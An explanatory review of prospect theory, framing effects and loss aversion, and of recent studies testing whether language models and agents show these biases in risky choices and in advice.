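# Loss framing, sunk costs and risk seeking in language models that make sequential decisions

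## Expected value, prospect theory and language-model agents

Psychologists and economists study how losses affect people's decisions. People tend to choose differently when an outcome is framed as a loss instead of a gain. They also tend to keep paying for a failing project because of sunk costs, the money they have already spent and can't recover. Many take larger risks once they are behind. Researchers now run similar experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Besides answering single questions, these models carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing software, where an early loss can influence every later decision. The experiments often use expected value as a benchmark.

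### Expected value and attitudes to risk

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A ticket with a 50% chance of paying 1,000 dollars and a 50% chance of paying nothing has an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500 dollars. The average payout over thousands of such tickets comes close to 500 dollars, although no single ticket pays that amount.

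A risk-neutral chooser cares only about this average and is indifferent between the ticket and 500 dollars in cash. A risk-averse chooser prefers the cash and would take somewhat less, perhaps 450. A risk-seeking chooser keeps the ticket unless somebody offers more than 500. The same terms apply to losses. People who buy insurance are risk-averse, since they pay a premium larger than their average loss to avoid a small chance of a very large one.

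Economists traditionally explain risk aversion with expected utility theory, in which people average the utility (usefulness) of the possible outcomes instead of the amounts of money. An extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. The second $500 therefore adds less utility than the first, so a sure $500 is better than a 50% chance of $1,000. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats expected utility as a theory of how people should decide, and adds that classical economics often used it to describe how they actually decide. The theory has not always described people's actual choices well.

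### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe the choices people actually make. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised the theory and estimated its parameters. In the theory, a person first forms a picture of the options, which includes a reference point such as a starting balance or a purchase price. The person then values each outcome as a gain or loss relative to that point, not by the total wealth it would leave them with.

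The value function has two parts, where x is the change from the reference point:

v(x) = x^α for gains

v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

The exponent α sets the curvature. When α is below 1, each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, so the step from $0 to $100 feels larger than the step from $900 to $1,000. The multiplier λ measures loss aversion, which is how much more a loss weighs than an equal gain. At λ = 1 they weigh the same.

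To estimate these numbers, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between a gamble and a series of sure amounts, over three one-hour sessions. The students received a flat fee, so their choices could not lose them money. The median α was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25. Much later work quotes these two figures as if they described people in general, although a sample of 25 students is weak evidence for that.

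Prospect theory also includes probability weighting, meaning that people act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and moderate and high ones were smaller. The 1992 formula replaces a probability p with the weight p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with a median γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 5% chance of a gain counts for about 13%, and a 50% chance for about 42%. The students valued a 5% chance of 100 dollars at 14 dollars, nearly three times its expected value, and a 50% chance of the same prize at only 36 dollars.

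Probability weighting therefore reverses the usual attitudes to risk when probabilities are small, so the claim that people "seek risk in losses" is incomplete. With chances of 50% or more, 88% of the students' choices about gains were risk-averse and 87% of their choices about losses were risk-seeking. With chances of 10% or less, 78% of their choices about gains were risk-seeking (as when people buy lottery tickets) and 80% of their choices about losses were risk-averse.

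### Two worked examples

Both of the following examples leave out probability weighting, to keep the arithmetic short, and use α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25.

A chooser is offered either a sure 500 dollars or a 50% chance of 1,000. The sure amount has a value of 500^0.88, about 237, and the gamble has a value of 0.5 × 1,000^0.88, about 218. The chooser therefore takes the sure amount, although both options have the same expected value. If the choice is instead between a sure loss of 500 dollars and a 50% chance of losing 1,000, the values are −2.25 × 237, about −534, and −2.25 × 218, about −491. The chooser now takes the gamble because its value is less negative.

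λ plays no part in this reversal. It multiplies both options in the loss version, so it cancels, and the gamble would win with λ at 1 or at 10. The reversal comes entirely from curvature. (Probability weighting would only widen the gap, since it shrinks the weight of a 50% chance in both versions.) The same fact limits what researchers can measure. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, a comparison of risky choices in 20 language models, could not separate λ from a second parameter, the decisiveness of a model's choices, when every outcome was a loss. They fitted separate decisiveness parameters for gains and losses instead, and used the ratio of the two as a stand-in for loss aversion.

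The second example is a coin flip that wins 110 dollars or loses 100. Its expected value is +5 dollars, so a risk-neutral chooser accepts. Under prospect theory the gain has a value of 110^0.88, about 63, and the loss a value of −2.25 × 100^0.88, about −129. The two outcomes are equally likely and the loss weighs about twice as much as the gain, so the chooser refuses. The refusal is due to λ, which is 2.25 here. With λ = 1 the comparison would be 63 against 58 and the chooser would accept, but any λ above roughly 1.09 leads to a refusal. One refused bet is therefore weak evidence of how large someone's λ is. Tversky and Kahneman got a better measure by varying the prize. Against an even chance of losing 100 dollars, the median student wanted a possible gain of 202.

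Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, shows that the diminishing usefulness of money cannot explain the refusal. Suppose that a person maximises expected utility and, at every level of wealth, refuses a coin flip that would lose them 100 dollars or win them 110. Then the 110 dollars above their current wealth must be worth no more to them in total than the 100 dollars below it, so the average dollar above is worth at most 10/11 of the average dollar below. The usefulness of an extra dollar therefore falls to at most 10/11 of its earlier level over a stretch of 210 dollars, and does so again over each further 210. If the person were 21,000 dollars richer, they would value an extra dollar at less than a ten-thousandth of what it is worth to them today. They would also refuse an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or winning any sum, however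 large, but nobody believes that real people who refuse the small bet would do this.

Rabin proposed loss aversion as the explanation, and Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020) tested it against the alternatives in *Resolving Rabin's paradox*. One alternative was that people give an even chance of winning less than half the weight. To test this, they measured the probability that each participant weighted as one half, then offered the bet again at that probability. In their experiment, the reference point and loss aversion accounted for the refusals, and neither probability weighting nor curvature contributed. They posed the bet as a yes-or-no offer, a format that earlier research had linked to especially strong loss aversion. They also acknowledge that other researchers have raised serious arguments against loss aversion in general.

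An older result from Tversky and Kahneman illustrates the role of the reference point. When the worse outcome of a coin flip fell from −20 to −50 dollars, students wanted the better outcome to rise by 62 dollars to compensate. When every amount was 70 dollars higher, so that no outcome was a loss, they wanted a rise of only 29 dollars for the same 30-dollar drop.

### Framing, reflection and loss aversion

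The first example shows the reflection effect, in which people avoid risk when choosing between real gains and seek it when choosing between real losses of the same size. The person in the loss version ends up poorer, so the two versions are different situations, and a person can choose differently in each without contradiction.

A framing effect occurs when the description of a choice changes what a person chooses, even though the outcomes are identical. This violates the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to equivalent choices. Suppose that a person receives 1,000 dollars and must then either give back 500 or flip a coin to decide whether to give back everything or nothing. The person ends up with either a sure 500 dollars or an even chance of 1,000, as in the gain version of the first example. Someone who compares these amounts with their balance before receiving the money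 sees gains and takes the sure 500, while someone who compares them with their balance afterward sees losses and flips the coin.

Loss aversion, in the second example, concerns how much losses count relative to gains within one bet, so it can appear with only one version of the question.

The reflection effect, loss aversion and framing effects can each occur without the others, so each needs its own experiment. A decision-maker with α = 0.88 and λ = 1 shows the reflection effect but accepts a coin flip to win 110 or lose 100. One with α = 1 and λ = 2.25 refuses the flip but is indifferent in both versions of the first example. A third might have both of the 1992 values but always count from the same starting balance, however the question is worded. It would show the reflection effect and loss aversion but no framing effect. In a language model, a framing effect might come only from a learned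 association between the word "lose" and bold action, without a stable value function.

Published tests do not always separate a change in wording from a change in the situation. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five language models a coaching decision with three tactics of equal expected value: half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two. In the "gain" version, the match was tied, and 111 of 125 answers chose the certain half-point. In the "loss" version, the team trailed by 15 points with two minutes left and the tactics could only stop the deficit from growing. There, 107 of 125 answers chose the 25% chance of two points. The difference cannot be attributed to framing alone, because half a point can win a tied match but is useless to a team 15 points down.

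Ge and colleagues also report "frame consistency", which gives the highest score to a chooser who switches options when gains become losses. This scoring is right for mirror-image bets with unequal expected values, because the option with the better average gain has the worse average loss. But a chooser with a perfect reflection effect would also get the highest score. The measure is informative, but a low score is not the same finding as a framing effect in the strict sense.

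### What a departure from expected value shows

A chooser who turns down a bet with a positive expected value is not maximising the average amount of whatever the experimenter counted. That alone does not show that the chooser is inconsistent, since they may have stable preferences that include an aversion to risk. Expected utility theory allows for this when each additional unit of money is worth less to the chooser than the last. Some philosophers would also count as rational some risk-averse preferences that the theory rules out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility covers all rational preferences.

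Rabin's argument limits this defence when stakes are small, since an expected-utility maximiser should be close to risk-neutral over 100 dollars. The defence is harder to assess for a language model, which has no savings of its own. Unless the question specifies whose money is at stake and how much they have, a cautious answer could reflect a reasonable guess that the user cannot afford the loss.

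Maximising expected value can be a bad goal when stakes are large or bets are repeated. Suppose a bet doubles the stake with a probability of 60% and otherwise loses it. Someone who starts with 1,000 dollars and stakes everything ten times has an expected final balance of about 6,190 dollars, but a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing. Staking everything maximises expected value in each of the ten bets, yet few people would want an assistant to bet this way for them.

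When options have equal expected values, as in Payne's test, a risk-neutral chooser may pick any of them. No single answer therefore departs from expected value, and only a pattern across versions of the question is informative. A framing effect is the most serious such pattern, because no attitude to risk justifies giving different answers to the same question.

### Language models and agents

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Ge and colleagues posed each question ten times and recorded how often a model chose each option.

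The prompt is the text that a user or developer sends to the model. The context is all the text available to the model when it produces the next word: the prompt, the conversation so far and whatever the model has already written. Ordinary use does not change a model the way training does, so an earlier event can affect a later choice only if the context contains some trace of it.

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem step by step before answering, while conversational models answer without a long reasoning phase. Ge and colleagues tested frontier models of both kinds and found that the reasoning models' choices correlated at 0.86 or higher with those of an ideal risk-neutral chooser, while the conversational models' correlations stayed below 0.5. Comparisons between variants of the same open model suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause. The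 conversational models did not closely match people either, as the highest correlation between any frontier model and the 360 human participants was 0.42. These results come from one-off choices built on three basic pairs of gambles, and the models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, already have successors.

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps. The model writes an action, such as a command to run a program or an order to buy shares. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's context. The model then writes its next action based on this longer context, and the loop continues until the model marks the task as finished or reaches a limit on time or money.

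### From one question to a sequence

Earlier outcomes remain in an agent's context and can move its reference point. Suppose an agent that started with 1,000 dollars has lost 300 and is now offered a coin flip for 300. If the reference point is the current 700, the flip is an even chance of gaining or losing 300, and with the 1992 values the agent refuses because the loss weighs more than twice as much as the gain. If the reference point is the original 1,000, the agent is already down 300, and the same flip either erases that loss or doubles it to 600. Refusing then has a value of about −340 and the flip about −313, so the agent accepts. Prospect theory does not specify which reference point applies, and Tversky and Kahneman wrote that no formal theory of framing was available. Measuring from the original amount is one possible route to loss chasing, in which a gambler raises the stake after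 a loss to win the money back.

Ge and colleagues showed models lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of stated odds. The choices of every frontier model moved away from expected value, and those of conversational models moved much further. Although the context contained a record of outcomes, these decisions were not sequential, because the models had not made the choices that produced the payoffs and their answers did not affect later questions. An agent's own record includes its decisions as well as their results.

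Because stakes accumulate, judging risks one at a time can lead to different choices than judging them together. Rabin discusses a coin flip that wins 200 dollars or loses 100. Many people refuse a single flip, yet a hundred flips together have an expected gain of 5,000 dollars and a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing any money. A loss-averse agent that considers the flips one at a time, and measures gains and losses from its current balance, would refuse all hundred. Judging bets one at a time can also lead an agent to accept too much risk, as with the ten all-or-nothing bets described earlier, which each look good alone but are ruinous as a series.

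Finally, an agent has to decide when to stop, unlike a model that answers a single question with a fixed set of options. An agent that has failed three times to repair a program can try again, change its approach, or report that it has not succeeded. The effort it has already made is the same whichever it picks, so that effort should not in itself affect the choice. The failures may still be informative, because three failed repairs make a fourth of the same kind less likely to work. A test of whether past losses distort a choice therefore has to control for what the agent could reasonably learn from them. Coin flips with stated odds do this, because the last flip gives no information about the next.

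## How wording and presentation change a risky choice

The best-known test of framing is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. Officials expect a disease to kill 600 people, and the respondent chooses between two plans. In the gain wording, one plan saves 200 people, and the other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the loss wording, 400 people die under the sure plan, and the gamble has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die. In the original study, 72% of respondents chose the sure plan in the gain wording and only 22% in the loss wording.

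This reversal is an error only if both wordings describe the same outcomes. If exactly 200 of the 600 people survive, exactly 400 die, so both versions offer the same sure plan and the same gamble. Switching plans when the wording changes then violates what psychologists call description invariance. Both plans save 200 people on average, so a person may reasonably prefer either, but that preference should not depend on the wording.

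### Whether "200 saved" means exactly 200

Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, disputes the premise that the two wordings mean the same thing. People often use a number as a minimum, so "200 people will be saved" can mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" can mean at least 400. If so, the sure plan is better in the gain wording, and it makes sense to switch plans when the wording changes. Mandel asked participants how they had understood the number in a similar problem about a war zone, and 64% had read it as "at least" and 30% as "exactly". The framing effect appeared only among those with the "at least" reading. Another version said that the sure option would save 200 people and not save 400. Only 24% then read the number as "at least", and the wording no longer affected choices.

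A simpler remedy is to add the word "exactly". When Mandel did this, the difference between the two wordings fell from 32 points to 16, but the drop was not statistically significant. In *Exactly*, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the experiment with about 98 people per condition instead of 38, and found a strong framing effect despite the added word. A colleague of theirs had used "exactly" in classes for years, and over two years, 63% of those students chose the sure plan in the gain wording and 25% in the loss wording.

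These results are compatible because adding "exactly" removes the ambiguity but keeps the frame, whereas telling every participant both how many people survive and how many die removes the ambiguity and weakens the frame. Ambiguity therefore probably explains only part of the framing effect in humans.

### Whether models have memorised the problem

The disease problem and its result appear in many textbooks and articles, so a language model trained on such text could reproduce the human pattern from memory. Memory could therefore explain early results from classic vignettes, including the framing effect that Binz and Schulz reported for GPT-3 in 2023.

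*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, on the original problem and an edited version. The loss wording raised the probability Jev gave to the gamble by 34 points in the original problem but lowered it by 11 points in the edited version. This reversal suggests familiarity with the original text more than a stable attitude to losses, although with only one edited version, other differences between the stories could also explain it.

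The change in wording hardly affected Jev's choices. Jev picked the sure option in all 500 answers to the original gain wording and in 97% of answers to the loss wording. It always selects the option with the highest probability, and the sure option's probability fell from about 95% to about 60%, which was still the highest. A language model that picks its words partly at random would choose the sure option less often after a shift of that size.

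### Six models and mirrored scenarios

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) wrote four scenarios with the same structure as the famous disease problem: 600 people in an outbreak, a reserve fund of $600,000, 600 units of city equipment in the path of a storm, and 600 hectares of forest near a wildfire. The safe option always saves a third, and the gamble saves everything or nothing. In the outbreak and the storm, the gamble succeeds one time in three, so the two options have equal expected value. For the fund and the wildfire, the chance of success is unknown but plausibly between 10% and 50%, so which option is better on average depends on the reader's estimate of that chance.

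Every scenario also had a mirrored version, which gave the same facts in the opposite wording. A model might take more risks with equipment than with people, so each topic appeared equally often as a gain and as a loss. The topic therefore cannot produce a difference between the two wordings. Each model answered each version 30 times in new conversations, with the order of the options shuffled. With paraphrases and the extra conditions described below, this produced 11,519 choices.

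When given only the scenario, all six models chose the safe option less often under loss wording than under gain wording. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, which chose the safe option 84% of the time under gain wording and 5% under loss wording. The gap among people in the original disease problem was 50 points.

The researchers then let the models read more before they chose. Seven information cards covered cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who is affected, with one line on each option. A model saw the titles, named up to two, three or four cards, read them, and answered A or B. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

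| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Seventeen of the 18 gaps with cards are smaller than the same model's gap without cards. Before most of the runs, Chandramouli and Gernand decided to treat a gap as negligible only if its whole confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. But only two of the 18 gaps met that standard, GPT-4.1's with four cards and Qwen3's with two.

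Most of the cards favour the safe option, so these results don't show that information reduces the framing effect. In the outbreak, for example, the gamble takes effect two weeks later and has unknown side effects. The models already chose the safe option at least 83% of the time under gain wording, so a push toward safety would mostly raise that share under loss wording. This would shrink the gap between the two wordings even if the models were as sensitive to wording as before. The cards also mention both what each option keeps and what it loses, much like Mandel's completed options.

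Some of the drop in the gap from no cards to two may also come from a change in prompt format. Without cards, a model answered in one turn; with cards, it first chose what to read and then answered. The format was the same for two and four cards. Between those two conditions, the gap fell by a further 6.7 to 12.5 points in four models, but rose by 8 points in Qwen3 and by 30 in GPT-4o-mini. The slant of the cards cannot easily explain GPT-4o-mini's result, because the model read more material in favour of the safe option, yet its safe choices under loss wording fell from 60% to 34%.

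Much of the remaining framing gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one sentence in the outbreak scenario. When the safe option read "400 people will die for certain", GPT-4.1 chose it in 66 of 90 runs with cards and GPT-4o in 59 of 90. In every other scenario, both models chose the safe option at least 96% of the time. Without the outbreak scenario, their framing gaps with cards were between 0 and 3 points. Memorization may be responsible, since the outbreak scenario is the closest to the disease problem, but so may the mention of deaths, since the gain version refers only to people saved.

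Without cards, rewording a scenario while keeping its frame also changed the gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. An exact figure from a single wording of one vignette is therefore not very reliable.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

All six of these models answered without a reasoning phase. Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason before it answers, but Chandramouli and Gernand switched this off so that every model would respond directly. Ge and colleagues, by contrast, tested both kinds of model. Their three pairs of gambles were:

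- a 33% chance of 100 dollars, or a 34% chance of 96
- an 80% chance of 5,000 dollars, or 3,500 for certain
- a 10% chance of 7 dollars, or a 20% chance of 4

Each pair also had a version in which the amounts were losses. The researchers varied the order of the options, how they presented the odds, and whether they asked for an explanation, for a total of 324 questions per model.

Frontier reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) made similar choices to one another, as did frontier conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). Correlations were above 0.8 within each group but typically 0.6 or lower between them. Swapping the positions of the two options often changed a conversational model's choice, which no attitude to risk can explain. It had almost no effect on the reasoning models' choices.

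Most models came closer to choosing by expected value when asked to justify their choice in one sentence. Asking for a mathematical justification instead often reversed part of this shift in conversational models. Ge and colleagues suggest that a model without mathematical training may respond to such a request by writing more without reasoning better.

The evidence that mathematical training causes the split rests on three open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B. For each, the version trained for mathematics or step-by-step reasoning made choices closer to expected value than the ordinary version did.

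### Stated odds and past results

Ge and colleagues stated the odds in some questions and, in others, gave a list of past payoffs drawn from the same odds. For an option with an 80% chance of paying $5,000, a typical list of 20 payoffs contains about sixteen of $5,000 and four of zero, in random order. They call the difference in choices between the two formats the description-history gap.

When people saw histories, their choices moved closer to expected value, whereas the frontier models' choices moved further from it. Among the reasoning models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little and Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more, but most of the smaller open models changed sharply. Reasoning training alone therefore does not guarantee that a model will use a history well.

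Chance accounts for some of this gap. Twenty results are too few to tell whether an option pays 33% or 34% of the time, since chance alone typically moves the count by about two. Even a model that calculated the averages perfectly would sometimes choose the option with the lower true average. But both groups of models read histories drawn in the same way, so chance does not explain why conversational models shifted so much further. Frontier conversational models came closer to expected value with 100 payoffs than with 20. Lack of room is an unlikely explanation, because the lists were short compared with the amount of text these models can handle.

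The gap matters for agents because they mostly work from histories. An agent that depends on an unreliable online service sees a log with 14 successful calls and 6 failures, rather than a stated success rate of 70%. It has to estimate the rate before it can weigh the risk, and it can make a mistake at either step. A model that does well on questions with stated odds may therefore do worse in practice. Real logs are also messier than these lists, with results scattered among error messages, code and earlier plans.

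### The same odds in different stories

The topic of a decision can matter as much as gains and losses. Payne reused the three options from the coaching decision, with the same points and odds, in six other scenarios. Most did not produce the same extreme swing toward risk.

In a business merger, the frame made almost no difference. The models chose the safe option 66% of the time in the loss version and 62% in the gain version, and never chose the riskiest. In a career decision, they chose the safe option more often in the loss version (87%) than in the gain version (42%), the reverse of the usual pattern. In a border dispute, they opened negotiations in 68% of answers to the gain version but only 25% in the loss version, where they usually matched the other side's forces. They never chose all-out military action there, but they did in 12 of 245 answers when Payne posed the same dispute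 in French.

Payne concludes that models pick up attitudes to risk from the language of each field. That is plausible, but here too the loss versions change the facts. In the loss version of the career scenario, the worker's industry is collapsing amid widespread layoffs, which is a good reason to take a guaranteed job. The border dispute is closer to a pure rewording, since opposing troops occupy the disputed region in both versions. However, only the loss version states that the land rightfully belongs to the model's own country.

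Payne also removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3, a reasoning model, the bare mathematics. The models rated the options equal in 396 of 400 answers, regardless of the frame. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompt defined an outcome's value as its size and called for the highest average, so a model that followed the instructions had to find a tie. A follow-up that required a single choice is more informative. The models chose the certain half-point in all 399 valid answers, although nothing in the prompt favoured certainty.

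### High-stakes advice

People often ask a chatbot whether they should do something, rather than which of two gambles to take. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied such questions in health, finance, careers and law. In one, a user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. The gain wording gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss wording gives a 40% chance that the investment will not lead to one. The benchmark has 240 such scenarios at four levels of probability, and seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

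The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain", and reversals between yes and no made up only 0.6%. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer most often, in 63% of cases, and the other six models did so in 22% to 33%. Random variation is too small to explain these changes. In a follow-up with three of the models, repeated answers to the same wording disagreed 7% of the time, compared with 34% for different wordings.

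In 92% of the changes, the loss wording made the advice more cautious, moving the model from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain". This is the opposite of its effect in the disease problem, but the two findings are consistent. In the disease problem, the loss wording makes the sure option look bad, and the gamble offers a chance to avoid the loss. In the startup question, the risky action is the only option offered, and the loss wording draws attention to its possible failure. The effect of loss wording therefore depends on which option it makes look worse.

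One could defend the models much as Mandel defends people. A user who mentions the chance of failure may be expressing doubt, and a human adviser might respond to that. Most of the scenarios also leave out what the user wants and can afford, so "uncertain" may often be a sensible answer. But someone who wants advice based on the odds would want the same answer whether the question gives the chance of success or the chance of failure.

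Zhang and colleagues cut the changes from 34% to 23% by telling the models to ignore the wording and use the underlying probabilities. Rewriting the question to state both probabilities cut them to 6.7%, roughly the level of random variation. The rewriting turns both versions into the same sentence, so this result does not mean that the models became less sensitive to wording. It is still useful because software can rewrite a question before the model receives it, which makes the answers consistent, though not necessarily good.

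### Whether reasoning protects against framing

Chandramouli and Gernand found large gaps in every model they tested, while Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models were almost unaffected by gains and losses. The results differ partly because the two teams tested different kinds of model. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash appear in both studies, and Ge and colleagues class both as conversational models, which they also found to be sensitive.

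The two studies also measured different things. Chandramouli and Gernand reworded the same outcomes, whereas Ge and colleagues turned gains into real losses and scored models as consistent when they switched options. A model might always take the certain 3,500 dollars over the 80% chance of 5,000, and also always accept a certain loss of 3,500. It would be consistently cautious and show no gap in Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios, but it would get the lowest possible score for frame consistency under Ge and colleagues' scoring. A group that split evenly in both versions would get the highest. This may be why people appeared less sensitive to framing than conversational models, which surprised Ge and colleagues.

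Calculating the averages also helps a model more with Ge and colleagues' pairs than with the outbreak and storm scenarios. One option in each pair always has the better average, which gives a model that works out the averages a reason to choose it in either version. In the outbreak and storm scenarios the averages are equal, so the wording can still influence which option the model chooses.

Payne's results suggest that this happens. Claude Sonnet 4 took more risk in the loss version of the border dispute, and the shift was only slightly smaller when it reasoned first. The effect on o3 was about half as large but still statistically significant. In two answers about a military crisis, o3 calculated that all three options were equal, then chose to match the other side's forces in one and to negotiate in the other.

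The evidence from advice tentatively supports the same conclusion. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can reason at length, changed their recommendations in about a third of cases. However, Zhang and colleagues do not report how much reasoning they allowed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was only 14% in a smaller test with more conversational questions.

The most direct test would give reasoning models options of equal value and change only the wording, but none of these studies did this. Payne gave reasoning models options of equal value but changed the facts along with the frame, while Chandramouli and Gernand kept the facts fixed but tested no reasoning models. So far, there is good evidence that reasoning models choose well when arithmetic shows which option is better, but little evidence that they resist the influence of wording when the options are equal in value.

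## Whether language models weigh losses more than gains

Testing for loss aversion requires bets with both a possible gain and a possible loss. Recent models show little loss aversion in such bets, at least when the stakes are small. Earlier studies reported values of λ, the weight given to losses relative to gains, from almost zero to above six. Much of that spread probably comes from how the researchers posed the bets and analysed the answers.

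### Estimating λ from a series of choices

The simplest method fixes the possible gain and varies the possible loss. Suppose a chooser accepts an even chance of winning 6 dollars or losing 4, but refuses when the loss rises to 5. A loss of between 4 and 5 dollars would therefore balance the gain, so λ lies between 6/5 = 1.2 and 6/4 = 1.5. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), a study of decision biases in ChatGPT and Qwen, takes the midpoint, 1.35.

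This method assumes that value rises in proportion to money (α = 1). More generally, an even chance of winning G or losing L balances when G^α = λL^α, so λ = (G/L)^α. Someone who requires a possible gain of at least $200 to risk losing $100 has a λ of 2 if α is 1, but only 1.41 if α is 0.5. Researchers therefore estimate α as well, usually from choices that involve only gains. Someone who is indifferent between a certain $40 and an even chance of $100 or nothing has an α of about 0.76, because 40^0.76 is about half of 100^0.76.

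Real choosers are not perfectly consistent, so most studies fit a formula for the probability of taking the gamble. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) uses a standard version:

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ(V_gamble − V_sure)))

Each V is the prospect-theory value of an option, and μ is the chooser's decisiveness. At μ = 0 every choice is a coin toss, and at a high μ the chooser almost always takes the option with the higher value. Researchers then estimate the α, λ and μ that make the observed choices most likely. They limit the range of values they search (0.5 to 5 for λ here), so an estimate at either limit may be unreliable.

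We cannot estimate λ from choices among pure losses alone. If the options are a certain loss of S and an even chance of losing L, the gamble's advantage is λ(S^α − 0.5L^α). The formula multiplies this by μ, so only the product of μ and λ affects the prediction. For these choices, the predictions are the same with λ = 2 and μ = 1 as with λ = 1 and μ = 2. Bets that mix a gain with a loss allow us to estimate λ separately, because the point at which the gain and loss balance depends on λ but not on μ.

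The problem can return when researchers fit all the questions together with a single μ. The gain questions then determine μ and the loss questions determine μλ, so a chooser who is merely more consistent about losses gets a λ above 1. The ratio that Ge and colleagues used as a proxy for loss aversion measures this kind of consistency, not how large a potential gain must be for a model to risk a loss.

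### How models rate gains and losses

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) compared models' choices with their ratings of how outcomes would feel. They tested nine chat models in June 2026 and a tenth model, without chat training, earlier that year. Each chat model completed the experiment 30 times with different bets. In the rating task, the model had a 50% chance of winning or losing a stated amount, from £0.20 to £12, and otherwise got nothing. It rated the win or loss from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Marks and Vollberg do not treat these ratings as evidence that models feel anything.

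When each outcome appeared in a separate prompt, the amount had little effect on the models' ratings. The curve fitted to Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings gives a rating of about 25 for a win of £1 and 27 for a win of £10. Across the nine models, the exponent that corresponds to α ranged from 0.01 to 0.37, far below the 0.88 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated from people's choices.

Eight of the nine models also rated gains more strongly than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 or more close to +50 and losses of the same size about −26. The ninth model, Llama 3.1 70B, rated losses more strongly for amounts below about £2 and gains more strongly for larger amounts. In the human experiment that Marks and Vollberg adapted, people rated gains and losses about equally.

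Two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated all 40 outcomes in one prompt. Their ratings became nearly proportional to the amounts, with exponents between 0.87 and 0.98. GPT-5 nano no longer rated gains more strongly than losses, and Kimi K2.5 now rated losses slightly more strongly than gains. In 25 of its 30 runs, GPT-5 nano used the rounded amount as its rating, such as +12 for a win of £12 and −12 for a loss of £12. This is an easy way to fill in a list and doesn't require estimating how an outcome would feel.

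The list format is only part of the explanation. In a third condition, the two models rated outcomes one at a time with their earlier ratings in view. The exponents rose from 0.16–0.20 to 0.34–0.56, although they varied widely between runs. GPT-5 nano still rated small gains more strongly than small losses, while Kimi K2.5 showed no clear difference.

### What the same models chose

The choice task used the same range of amounts. A third of the questions offered a choice between a guaranteed £0 and a bet with an even chance of a gain or a loss. The estimates of λ below come from these mixed bets. The last column shows the gain that would balance an even chance of losing £5, calculated from Marks and Vollberg's fitted λ and curvatures.

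| Model | λ | Gain that balances a £5 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | £8.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | £5.50 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | £5.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | £5.30 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | £5.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | £5.60 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | £5.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | £5.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.88 | £2.50 |

The median student in Tversky and Kahneman's study wanted a possible gain of about twice the possible loss, which would be about £10 for the £5 loss here. Marks and Vollberg cite a recent meta-analysis in which the average human λ was 1.96. Seven of the nine models needed only slightly more than £5. The small excess may reflect how the models settle ties, since most models took the sure option when both options had the same expected value.

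The two outliers are hard to interpret. Llama 4 Maverick took only 32% of the gambles with the higher expected value and 23% of those with the lower, and no version of prospect theory fitted its choices well. GPT-4o-mini took 54% of the gambles with the lower expected value. Their values of λ may reflect a weak response to the amounts more than a specific response to losses.

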